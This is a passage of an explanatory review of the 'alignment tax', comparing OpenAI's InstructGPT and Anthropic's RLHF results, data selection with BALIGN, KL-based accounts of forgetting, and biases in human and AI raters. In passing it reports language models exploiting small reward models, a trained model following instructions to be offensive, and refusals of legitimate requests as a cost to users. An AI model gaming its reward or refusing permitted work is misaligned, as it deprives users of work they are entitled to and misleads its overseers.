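The preference data may also matter, apart from how the training algorithm uses it. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) present BALIGN, a method that scores each pair of answers on three features to find pairs that cause a lot of forgetting and teach little.

The most important feature in BALIGN is the margin, the average log-probability per token that the starting model gives to the preferred answer minus the same average for the rejected one. BALIGN penalizes large positive margins, where the model already ranks the pair correctly and has little to learn, and large negative margins, where training has to overturn a strong preference. For Llama, the penalty is three times as heavy on positive margins. BALIGN also penalizes a large difference in length between the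 two answers, because DPO sums log-probabilities over tokens and a long answer can dominate the update. The last feature is similarity in vocabulary to general training data.

To test the features separately, Kim and colleagues sorted a public preference dataset by each one, split it into fifths, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each fifth with DPO. Every run used the same number of pairs, so the amount of data can't explain differences in the results. They measured forgetting as the average drop in score on MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval (programming) and GSM8K (school arithmetic). They measured alignment gain on unseen pairs, as the increase in how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

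| Feature | Forgetting, lowest-risk fifth | Forgetting, highest-risk fifth | Gain, lowest-risk fifth | Gain, highest-risk fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.08 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 1.75 |
| Length difference | 0.38 | 2.19 | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| Similar vocabulary | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3.80 | 1.67 |

The margin makes a large difference, although most of the damage is in the worst fifth. The length result fits the Cantonese models whose answers changed form after DPO, since their preferred answers always had to be longer. Pairs with similar vocabulary taught the model less but caused no more forgetting than the others, which doesn't fit the theory behind the method, since Kim and colleagues argue that similar vocabulary makes gradients interfere.

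BALIGN adds the scores and keeps the lowest-risk 5% of pairs, or about 2,200. In this comparison every method except "all pairs" used 5% of the data:

| Training pairs | Llama, helpfulness: forgetting / gain | Llama, harmlessness: forgetting / gain | Qwen, helpfulness: forgetting / gain | Qwen, harmlessness: forgetting / gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.35 / 3.76 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
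| Random | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
| Selective DPO | 5.18 / 5.64 | 5.41 / 10.53 | 2.19 / 3.37 | 3.42 / 8.91 |
| OGS | 1.07 / 2.09 | 1.62 / 6.17 | 0.83 / −0.26 | 2.03 / 3.94 |
| BALIGN | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Much of the reduction in forgetting comes from training on less data. Compared with training on all pairs, training on a random 5% achieves between 58% and 97% of BALIGN's improvement. On Llama helpfulness, most of BALIGN's remaining lead over random selection comes from solving nine more of the 164 HumanEval problems, which may be luck. Its advantage in alignment gain is clearer, especially on harmlessness. The choice of pairs can still matter a great deal. Selective DPO keeps pairs that are easy for a separately trained model, and with 5% of the data it causes about as much forgetting as training on everything, or more.

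OGS provides a check on the conflicting-gradients explanation because it keeps examples whose gradients are perpendicular to a general-ability gradient. It led to less forgetting than random selection in the helpfulness runs but more in the harmlessness runs. The check is only a rough one because OGS was designed for supervised fine-tuning and selected examples using only the preferred answers.

Training on all the helpfulness pairs lowered Llama's score by about ten points on IFEval and nine on GSM8K, but only two or three on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, the two multiple-choice tests. Like InstructGPT's, its scores fell most on tests that required it to write its answer in a particular way. Kim and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and nobody rated the trained models' own answers.

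### Distance moved and the model's own answers

A random 5% of the pairs probably moves the model less than the full set does, so distance may explain some of these results. *RL's Razor* links forgetting to KL divergence on the new task. Its clearest experiment used a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even image. Suppose the network starts by giving an image of a 4 a 50% chance of being a 4, 10% of being an 8, and 40% of being odd. Reinforcement learning can scale up both even answers, to 83% and 17%, which gives a KL divergence from the starting distribution of ln(1/0.6), or 0.51. Supervised training on the label "8" also makes every answer even, but the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3.

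Forgetting in that experiment meant losing the ability to classify pictures of clothing. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in weights explained at most 58% and the change in internal activations about half. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depended on the divergence rather than the algorithm itself. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting, measured on general tests that included HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and MMLU.

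*Retaining by Doing* reports the same advantage for reinforcement learning on Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested them on the other two tasks and on mathematics and safety. Supervised training caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning even when it used correct answers the model had written before training began. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed much of the difference. The answers apparently have to come from the current model or a recent version of it.

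This seems to conflict with InstructGPT, where most of the tax in the PPO models probably arose during reinforcement learning, even though PPO trains on the model's own current answers. But a method can forget less than supervised fine-tuning and still forget some, and both papers compare methods by how much they forget for a given improvement on the new task. Ouyang and colleagues' figures can't be compared this way, because supervised fine-tuning and PPO were successive stages with different goals.

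The reward is probably a bigger difference. Both papers used rewards that were simply right or wrong. If a model already answers correctly a quarter of the time, it can become perfect by scaling up its correct answers, with a divergence of only ln 4, or 1.4. After that there is nothing more to gain, because all correct answers earn the same reward. InstructGPT's reward model gave every answer a different score, so there was nearly always a better answer to move towards. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

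$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. At InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{50}$, or about 5 × 10²¹. OpenAI stopped training long before that limit, but the reward still pulled the model much further than a right-or-wrong reward needs to.

Lin and colleagues' rejection sampling is the best available evidence that the reward determines whether scores fall. The method trains the model on its own answers and generates new ones every round, much as *Retaining by Doing* recommends, but it selects them with a learned reward model, and reading and translation scores still fell. So training a model on its own answers doesn't protect its scores if the reward keeps moving it away from its original behavior. The two papers on reinforcement learning also leave out translation and reading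 tests scored by word overlap, where InstructGPT lost most. InstructGPT lost little on HellaSwag, which *RL's Razor* includes.

Ye and colleagues' tests of later OpenAI models fit the two papers better, because most of the losses in those models came from fine-tuning on chosen answers and PPO added little. These tests are also the only evidence here on larger models, since the largest language model in either paper has 8 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues say that the link between divergence and forgetting has not been tested on frontier models.

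## Anthropic's finding that larger models gain

Most of the experiments on forgetting used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Anthropic tested seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that alignment lowered the smaller models' scores but mostly raised those of the two largest (13 and 52 billion). If this holds generally, the tax is a problem of small models, and experiments on them exaggerate it.

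### A prompt instead of training

Askell and colleagues published the first evidence in December 2021, using a prompt instead of preference training. Two of them wrote 14 fictional conversations between a person and a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and the team put this text before each test question. They wrote the prompt before the team built any evaluations of its own, so they probably didn't tune it to the results.

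Two of the tests involved writing code. In HumanEval, the model gets the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do, and must write the rest. QuixBugs is a collection of short programs with bugs, which the researchers turned into the same kind of task. They ran both tests on versions of their models with extra training on Python. The prompt lowered the smaller models' scores significantly on both tests and raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models.

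A prompt doesn't change a model's parameters, so the small models' losses can't come from forgetting. Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confused the small models. The large models' gains may have little to do with alignment. Along with adding the prompt, the researchers presented each problem as a conversation in which the assistant, before giving its code, says that it has tested the function and knows it is correct. A language model predicts text, and working code is more likely than broken code to follow that claim. The comparison changes the prompt's example conversations and the claim together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

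On Lambada, by contrast, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every model size, and this alignment tax had no clear relation to size. Lambada gives the model a passage from a novel and asks for the last word. For example, one passage about a character called Helen ends with "Not going to happen," replied, and the right answer is "Helen". Switching between formats of the test changed the scores by much more than the prompt did. The official version has no capital letters and puts spaces in odd places, as in "did n't". Another version has normal punctuation, and a third turns the task into filling in a blank.

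### Context distillation

A long prompt takes up space and computing time whenever anyone uses the model. Askell and colleagues therefore trained models to behave without the prompt as they would with it, which they call context distillation. If $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is a piece of text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training, the training minimizes

$$L(\theta)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

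Context distillation differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. Given a prompt that lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a model predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that texts tend to begin with 1, 2, 3, and doesn't predict 64 as the first number. Context distillation would train it to predict 64 first, without the list in its prompt.

The researchers ran the 52-billion-parameter model on ordinary texts with the prompt in front, and saved its probabilities for the 50 most likely tokens at each position. They then trained models of every size to match those probabilities without the prompt. Half the texts came from pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. On Lambada, the distilled models showed a small tax similar to that of the prompted models.

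Anthropic then used context-distilled models as the starting point for RLHF, a gentler preparation than OpenAI's training on demonstrations. The loss is a KL divergence averaged over existing text, like the pretraining term in PPO-ptx, so it discourages the model from abandoning anything the original would have predicted. Anthropic's procedure therefore included some pretraining text, though only before reinforcement learning began.

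### RLHF on seven tests

In April 2022, a month after the InstructGPT paper appeared, Bai, Jones and colleagues reported a similar pattern for RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful and honest reply, but for the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which the reward model then learned to score lower. Most of the results use about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The team trained the language models against the reward model with PPO, without mixing in pretraining text.

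The researchers averaged accuracy over seven tests. Five are multiple-choice: HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA (elementary science), and the easy and challenge sets of ARC (school science). The other two are Lambada and TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions.

In zero-shot tests, which include no worked examples, RLHF lowered the small models' average score and raised that of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. TriviaQA was the only zero-shot test on which RLHF didn't help the two large models. With examples, the large models scored about the same as their base models. Bai and colleagues present these scores as graphs. They describe the improvements as modest and the small models' taxes as "severe", and put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters. They write that the answer to whether alignment training compromises large models' capabilities "seems to be an almost-categorical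 no".

RLHF probably helped the large models in much the same way that worked examples do, by making the task clear. If it had given them new knowledge or better reasoning, they should have kept their zero-shot advantage when both models saw examples, but they didn't. InstructGPT's small models showed a similar pattern on sentiment, where a large zero-shot gain became a small loss once the prompt contained examples. The large Anthropic models lost nothing on average in few-shot testing, which is better evidence against a tax than their zero-shot gain, because a clearer understanding of the task can't hide damage as easily when the prompt already contains examples.

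Bai and colleagues hold that a model that can really follow instructions should do as well without examples as an unaligned model does with them. They say their own models are "very far" from this. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, RLHF helped large models, and helped more as size increased, but it closed a bit less than half of the gap.

The TriviaQA exception looks like a small version of OpenAI's results. TriviaQA is the only one of the seven tests that asks for a short factual answer without offering choices or a passage to continue. RLHF may have damaged the models' ability to recall facts, or it may have made them less likely to answer with a bare name. Either could lower accuracy, so the scores alone don't show which happened.

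### How much of the pattern is due to size

Nearly all of the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. Small models write different answers from the ones the reward model learned to judge, so the rewards they received were probably less reliable. Bai and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason their small models lost points. They also found RLHF harder to stabilize on small models and had to cut some runs short. So the small models' tax may come partly from a training setup that suited the largest model. To separate the effect of model size from that of the setup, someone would have to collect feedback on the small models' own answers and train them on it.

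The large models went through more RLHF than the small ones because their training was more stable. If more RLHF simply caused more damage, the large models should have lost the most.

The question format also affects the comparison between sizes. For MMLU, OpenBookQA and both ARC sets, the prompt listed the answer choices before asking for one. Bai and colleagues found that listing them tends to help large models and hurt small ones, so that scores jump suddenly at a certain size, which they call "arguably misleading". The list doesn't in itself favor an RLHF-trained model over a base model. But picking an option from a list is a lot like following an instruction, and RLHF may have taught the large models to do it better. If so, part of the gain on those four tests came from handling the format better. The HellaSwag prompt didn't list the choices, so this doesn't explain the gain there.

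Bai and colleagues found one clear drawback of RLHF. Their RLHF models were worse than a language model fine-tuned on Python at predicting answers from Stack Overflow, a programming site, but better at giving popular answers a higher probability than unpopular ones. Multiple-choice tests depend on this kind of comparison, so a model can improve on them while getting worse at predicting what people write. The pretraining term in PPO-ptx helps preserve text prediction, but Anthropic's tests gave little reason to use it.

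Bai and colleagues also observe that RLHF concentrates a model's probability on fewer outputs, which may not include the expected answer in a rigid test format. Given the start of a sentence such as "The CEO was a", the RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as the others to continue with a gendered word. A test that compares the probabilities of such words would mostly measure noise. They expect tests that let the model write freely, or that involve people, to be more informative in future.

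### Writing code

The HumanEval results are the most impressive evidence, because the human feedback contained almost no code. Bai and colleagues took models already trained on Python and gave them the usual RLHF on conversations. They left out the 3-billion-parameter model because its training was unstable. Scores fell for small models and rose for large ones, as on the other tests.

RLHF may make a model's attempts more alike, which can help when the model gets one try but hurt when it gets many. The researchers therefore measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts passes the tests, for $k$ from 1 to 100. For the 52-billion-parameter models, they tried ten combinations of sampling settings and kept the best for each model at each $k$, since a setting that suits one model may not suit the other. The RLHF model did better than the base code model at every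 $k$.

However, the base code model did slightly better than the RLHF model when prompted with example conversations, a couple of which involved code. At this size, a developer could therefore get the whole gain in coding without preference training. The prompt again contained the assistant's claim to have tested the function, so the comparison between the two methods wasn't equal. Even so, the result suggests that RLHF brought out an ability the base model already had.

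The researchers also put buggy code into the prompt. This usually makes a language model write worse code, because bugs tend to appear alongside other bugs in its training text. A helpful model would write correct code anyway. The RLHF models did no better than the models they started from, even after the researchers tried different sampling temperatures. This limits the claim that alignment improves coding, since a real change in the model's aims should have made a difference here.

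### Two sets of tests

It is tempting to read the InstructGPT paper and Anthropic's as opposite answers to the same question, but the two laboratories mostly tested different things:

| Kind of test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | HellaSwag, RTE, sentiment | HellaSwag, MMLU, OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge |
| Questions about a passage | SQuADv2, DROP, QuAC | none |
| Translation | French to English | none |
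| Writing summaries | news, Reddit | none |
| Resolving pronouns | Winograd | none |
| General knowledge | none | TriviaQA |
| Last word of a passage | none | Lambada |
| Writing code | none | HumanEval |

HellaSwag is the only capability test on both lists. Anthropic didn't report results on SQuAD, DROP or translation, where OpenAI's losses were largest. Anthropic describes alignment as compatible with summarization, but its evidence is that one reward model can learn to judge both summaries and conversations, which doesn't show how well the trained language models write summaries.

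OpenAI could also have reported an alignment bonus from its multiple-choice tests alone. Averaged over HellaSwag, RTE and sentiment, the largest PPO model scored about four points higher than GPT-3 zero-shot and two points higher few-shot, mostly because of RTE. The two papers may therefore differ mainly in their choice of tests.

Results from Lin and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model support this. Early in preference training, its multiple-choice scores rose while its reading and translation scores fell. A gain in multiple-choice scores therefore doesn't require a large model, although their baseline, unlike Anthropic's, had already gone through supervised fine-tuning.

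OpenAI's and Anthropic's results still disagree on HellaSwag. OpenAI's largest PPO model lost three to four points on it, while Anthropic's large models gained in the zero-shot setting. Size alone can't explain the difference. If RLHF improved every model above 10 billion parameters, OpenAI's model should have gained too, since it had 175 billion, more than three times as many as Anthropic's largest.

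### Differences in training

The training differed in several ways, any of which could have affected the scores:

| | OpenAI, plain PPO | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Largest language model | 175B | 52B |
| Before reinforcement learning | fine-tuning on demonstrations | context distillation |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 31,000 from customers | 137,000 from the feedback data, 369,000 written by a model |
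| Feedback | mainly on helpfulness | on helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Largest reward model | 6B | 52B |
| Strength of KL penalty | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Pretraining text during reinforcement learning | none | none |

Supervised fine-tuning is the most plausible cause of the HellaSwag loss, since OpenAI's largest SFT model also scored below GPT-3 on that test. If training on demonstrations caused the loss, Anthropic avoided it by leaving them out. This is only a guess, because Ouyang and colleagues didn't publish scores for PPO's actual starting model. Supervised fine-tuning also wouldn't explain most of the losses on SQuADv2 and translation.

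The size of the reward model may also help explain why OpenAI's largest language model lost the most. Bai and colleagues found that small reward models are easier to exploit. When they trained language models against reward models of the same size, the small language models eventually produced answers that the 52-billion-parameter reward model scored poorly. OpenAI trained its largest language model against a smaller reward model, which could have pushed it towards odd answers. Nobody has tested this by repeating OpenAI's training with a larger reward model.

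Anthropic's KL penalty was much weaker than OpenAI's, which should have made its models more likely to lose scores. Both laboratories measured reward on the same scale, so the strengths are roughly comparable. Bai and colleagues say that their models usually stayed within a divergence of 100 from their starting point. At 100, Anthropic's penalty subtracts 0.1 points of reward, and OpenAI's would subtract 2. Bai and colleagues suspect that their penalty made no difference and that they could have left it out. The large Anthropic models therefore kept their scores without pretraining text and with almost no penalty, the two things OpenAI relied on to limit how far its model changed. They might still have needed pretraining text or a stronger penalty to keep their scores on reading and translation.

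Bai and colleagues attribute their result to model size. They cite earlier research in which larger models learned more efficiently from fine-tuning and forgot less, and they regard aligned behavior as one more skill that a large model can add to those it already has. This explanation is reasonable for their own models, but InstructGPT's drops in zero-shot performance on reading tasks grew with model size.

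The claim has nevertheless become the usual summary of the evidence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews how different risks change as models grow, and still relies on the two Anthropic papers for the statement that the tax shrinks with scale. Its table of trends has no entry for a tax that gets worse, which is where InstructGPT's zero-shot reading results would belong.

Canale suggests a better way to compare sizes, which is to train each model to the same safety target and then measure how much capability it has lost. Neither laboratory did this. Anthropic gave its larger models more RLHF, while OpenAI used the same reward model for all three sizes and selected them by contractors' ratings, so in both cases the models differed in alignment as well as size.

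## The claim that preference training makes models more useful

Anthropic's benchmark gains are one argument for a negative alignment tax. Another is that people would rather use models that have had preference training. The InstructGPT paper, the source of the best-known alignment tax, also contains some of the strongest evidence for this second argument.

### What contractors preferred

OpenAI's contractors compared answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points). When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a few-shot prompt meant to make it follow instructions, InstructGPT still won 71% of the time (±4 points). Even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3, with or without that prompt, which suggests that RLHF did more for users than making the model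 a hundred times larger.

The contractors also marked specific faults. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs, more often than GPT-3 did. Raters' taste is less likely to explain these differences than to explain an overall preference.

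The strongest version of the argument adds that benchmarks test the wrong things. Contractors sorted customers' prompts by purpose:

| Purpose | Share of prompts (%) |
|---|---|
| Open-ended generation | 45.6 |
| Questions with no supplied text | 12.4 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2 |
| Chat | 8.4 |
| Rewriting | 6.6 |
| Summarization | 4.2 |
| Classification | 3.5 |
| Other | 3.5 |
| Questions about a supplied text | 2.6 |
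| Extracting information | 1.9 |

Generation and brainstorming prompts outnumber classification and question answering prompts by about three to one. SQuADv2 and DROP, where InstructGPT's losses were among the largest, test closed question answering, which accounts for 2.6% of prompts, and translation isn't listed as a category. The losses could therefore be real without affecting most of these customers.

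But the table covers only part of OpenAI's business. The prompts came mainly from the Playground, a web page where people could try an early version of InstructGPT. OpenAI used no data from customers' finished products and took at most 200 prompts from each user. A company that ran thousands of contracts a day through GPT-3 to extract names and dates would hardly show up. The table therefore probably understates the repetitive work that benchmarks resemble most.

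Ouyang and colleagues also trained models on public tasks and tested them on customers' prompts. FLAN and T0 are large collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each. To make the comparison fair, they kept the version of each model that InstructGPT's reward model scored highest. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%.

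The GPT-3 models fine-tuned on the public tasks in FLAN and T0 beat plain GPT-3 on a seven-point quality scale and roughly matched GPT-3 with the few-shot prompt, but they did worse than the model fine-tuned on contractors' demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues say they did worse because researchers choose public tasks that a program can mark easily, which leaves out most of what customers ask for, and because the tasks are less varied than real requests. The published benchmark results don't include the FLAN and T0 models, so we can't compare their gains on public tests with their shortfall on customers' prompts.

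### Pricing the tax in compute

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike treats the contractors' preference as evidence of a negative tax on "usability", which standard benchmarks don't capture well. He writes that base models are hard to work with "because they aren't trying to help you". He expects that most of OpenAI's customers would prefer InstructGPT even if OpenAI used far more computing power for each of the base model's answers, but he gives no measurement for this.

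His proposal to price a loss in extra inference compute, the computation a model uses when it answers, could put gains and losses in the same unit. But the arithmetic in his post needs a correction. Since he counts two answers per task as a 100% tax, four answers should count as 300%. If the model needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, its average compute is

$$0.9\times1+0.1\times4=1.3$$

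times the original, so the tax is 30%. Leike gets 40% because he multiplies four answers by 10%, which counts the first answer as an extra cost even though the unaligned model has to write one too.

Extra attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds and we can recognize when it does. Suppose a base model answers 75% of questions correctly and the aligned model 50%. If the aligned model has an even chance on every question, two attempts and a perfect checker bring it to 75%, so the tax is 100% more compute. If it always gets the same half wrong, no number of attempts will close the gap. A benchmark score of 50% fits both cases. InstructGPT's reading scores come from one answer per question, with no randomness in the choice of words, so we can't tell from them how much compute would make up the loss.

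Model size gives a rough estimate of the tax instead, since the computation per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. On customers' prompts, contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 about 135 times its size. InstructGPT therefore needs less than 1% of the compute for an equally good answer of the same length, a tax of about −99%. On zero-shot DROP, the largest InstructGPT scores 15.2 and the smallest GPT-3 scores 17.7. InstructGPT doesn't match GPT-3 there even with 135 times the compute, so the tax is above 13,000%, though the format of the answers may account for much of that. Both figures describe the same family of models, and an average of the two would depend almost entirely on the share of DROP questions among a customer's prompts.

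Leike adds that the preference figures don't account for content restrictions. If a model refuses legitimate requests, that is a further tax on its users, which these comparisons didn't measure.

### The LessWrong debate

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2024, bases a strategy on this idea. LessWrong's wiki had described zero tax as the best case, but the post proposes a better one, in which the properties that make a system aligned also make it more capable. Companies would then adopt the safer technique out of self-interest. The post notes that the leading AI companies had all adopted RLHF, probably because competition required it rather than because they feared a catastrophe.

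Their main example is GPT-4, which they call "far more useful and far more aligned" than its base model. They don't cite a measurement for this, though they quote Anthropic's conclusion that alignment training improved its large models. They also credit the gains of OpenAI's o1 models to a method that rewards each step of a model's reasoning, but a commenter pointed out that OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied using it in its documentation. They describe the negative tax as "fairly speculative and optimistic", and accept that developers would still sometimes have to choose between performance and alignment.

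One commenter objected that "useful" and "aligned" measure nearly the same thing here. A model that doesn't follow instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so a comparison with a base model will almost always favor the trained one. The commenter suggested that there would be a real tax if the base model often failed to do what was asked but sometimes did it very well, given the right prompt and some luck, while the trained model reliably did mediocre work. GPT-3 and plain PPO come fairly close to this on SQuADv2. Contractors preferred PPO's answers over GPT-3's on customers' prompts, but with worked examples GPT-3 scored almost 18 points higher on the test.

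Another commenter raised refusals, which users often complain about as a lack of capability, and predicted that telling raters to reward only helpfulness, and not harmlessness, would if anything make the model more capable. The writers replied that counting refusals as lost capability "might be a stretch", since GPT-4 differs from its base model in far more than what it refuses. They also distinguished techniques that developers can use for either safety or capability from those that inherently improve both, and put RLHF in the second group.

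InstructGPT suggests that RLHF makes models more useful by making them better at following instructions. While collecting training data, OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, and it allowed the model to carry out harmful requests. The researchers later had the models continue sentences under different instructions and used a program to score the results for toxicity. When told to be respectful, the largest InstructGPT model scored 0.196, compared with 0.233 for GPT-3. When told to be as biased and offensive as possible, it scored 0.400, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3. The training had made the model better at following both instructions. Whether RLHF also makes a model safer depends on what the raters reward.

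The 85% win rate therefore comes from something close to the helpfulness-only training that the commenter described. It is good evidence that training for helpfulness makes a model more useful, but it reflects little of the loss from teaching a model to refuse, which other researchers have measured separately.

A third reply distinguished the average effect of alignment work on usefulness from the difference in difficulty between building a safe, transformative AI and a dangerous one. Alignment work can make models more useful on average even if the safe AI is harder to build. The writers agreed, and said they were celebrating only techniques that would draw developers away from unsafe designs, not every capability gain from alignment research.

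Whether the tax is negative depends mostly on the baseline. Suppose a base model is worth 100 to its users, RLHF for helpfulness adds 20, and safeguards then take away 10. The safeguarded model is worth 110, so its tax is -10 compared with the base model. But a competitor can use RLHF and skip the safeguards, which gives a product worth 120. Leike worries about losing customers to such a competitor, so the relevant tax for adoption is +10. We can't infer the result of this second comparison from the contractors' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3.

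A related reply was that if a company knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability, spending on alignment instead is still a tax. The writers answered that some alignment techniques might be the cheapest way. They have a good case with RLHF in 2022, because training InstructGPT took very little computation compared with training GPT-3.

Two more exchanges went beyond current models. One commenter argued that RLHF makes the alignment problem worse because it trains models to avoid only the actions that people can recognize as bad, which hides the remaining failures. The writers conceded that RLHF is far from perfect and won't scale, but called the claim false for existing models, which by default don't explain how to make anthrax. Another commenter argued that an agent must become worse at pursuing its own goal if it also has to serve someone else's. Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of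 AE Studio, answered that a designer could make other people's interests part of the agent's own goal, and that this might even improve the agent's social skills. Ratings of chat answers can't settle either dispute, because raters don't mark down failures they can't see and InstructGPT wasn't an agent with its own goals.

### How far to trust the ratings

The contractors who supplied the training rankings also did the main evaluation, and OpenAI chose some training settings by their ratings. A high win rate therefore mainly shows that training taught the model to produce answers these contractors preferred. As a check, OpenAI also used a second group of contractors who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The final evaluation also used different instructions from training, generally putting truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness.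 But both groups came from the same hiring companies, and both had to guess what customers wanted because they hadn't written the prompts.

The choice of prompts could also have favored InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results. This is perhaps the best reason to think that the test itself didn't produce the preference.

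A harder problem is that people may prefer an answer for its length or style. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had been instructed to write each answer at one of three levels of quality. When the lawyers chose between two answers, they picked the one from the higher level 67% of the time. When they scored answers one by one against a detailed list of criteria, the higher-level answer scored higher only 54% of the time, with ties counted as half. So preferences can carry information about quality that a checklist misses. Choosing between answers also took less than half as long as scoring them.

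However, the better answers were usually also longer. The researchers had the model rewrite the weaker answers to reverse which answer in each pair was longer, then collected 300 more judgments. They estimate that about 66% of the better answers' advantage over chance was associated with length. This assumes that being longer helps a good answer as much as being shorter hurts it. If so, the lawyers would slightly favor the weaker answer when it was longer. Yang and colleagues caution that this need not be a bias, since careful legal work often takes more words. The extra length may also have improved the weaker answers.

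*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) draws a harsher conclusion from medicine, calling preference a poor proxy for safety. Clinicians chose between two answers to a medical question and scored both for accuracy and harmlessness. In 46% of about 5,200 comparisons, the preferred answer scored no higher on harmlessness than the rejected one. But most of those were ties. The preferred answer scored higher in 54% of comparisons and lower in only 4%, so when the scores differed, clinicians chose the less harmful answer about 93% of the time. When accuracy scores differed, they chose the more accurate answer about 97% of the time. Both percentages may be somewhat inflated, because a clinician who likes an answer may score it generously on everything.

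Elhassan and colleagues also found that "surface" features predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. They count clarity and completeness, as rated by the clinicians, among these features, though both are good reasons to prefer a medical answer. More worryingly, preferred answers tended to be longer, and long answers failed on accuracy about twice as often as short ones (50% against 24%). Length didn't necessarily cause the errors, since harder cases may have led to both longer answers and more mistakes.

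Results from the general public are mixed. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares several collections of human preferences, including votes from online arenas, where visitors choose between two models' answers. Unlike the other collections, the arena votes didn't clearly favor less harmful answers, so a model could rise in such a ranking without becoming safer. The arena answers also often differed in formatting, such as bold text and numbered lists, so style could have affected many votes. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), however, reports a consistent but modest length bias. Length alone couldn't separate preferred answers from rejected ones, and refusals made little difference either.

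These biases can grow or change direction when a program replaces the raters. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a length bias in every reward model tested, though not always towards longer answers. Developers had trained some of the models on data chosen to remove a preference for long answers, and this could leave them preferring short wrong answers to correct ones. According to *PRIMEAPE* (2026), two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, favored longer answers more than people did, by 11.3 and 9.9 points, while two smaller models favored them slightly less than people did. Win rates from an AI judge, like those Lin and colleagues used to test weight averaging, therefore need a separate check for length.

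The same biases could both raise ratings and lower benchmark scores. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes DPO training in which the preferred and rejected answers came from different models. In some of these pairs, one model's answers were consistently longer or formatted differently, so DPO could learn the difference in style without learning what makes an answer better. The researchers link this to the drops in performance they saw after DPO, although their evidence for formatting is a correlation.

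It's unclear how much of this applies to InstructGPT, because Ouyang and colleagues don't report win rates adjusted for length. But OpenAI told its contractors that a helpful answer shouldn't be overly long or rambling. Base models also tend to keep generating text after they have answered, so InstructGPT's answers weren't necessarily longer than the base model's.

InstructGPT's hedging is a clearer sign that the instructions given to raters affected its style. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedges partly because they told contractors to reward humility about what one knows. GPT-3 answered that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in, so a rater could still reasonably prefer InstructGPT's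 answer.

### Making an ability easier to reach

Even if the ratings are sound, a more useful model hasn't necessarily gained new abilities. When OpenAI announced InstructGPT, it described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with a prompt. The training used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining, which OpenAI took as a sign that the training could teach the model little that was new.

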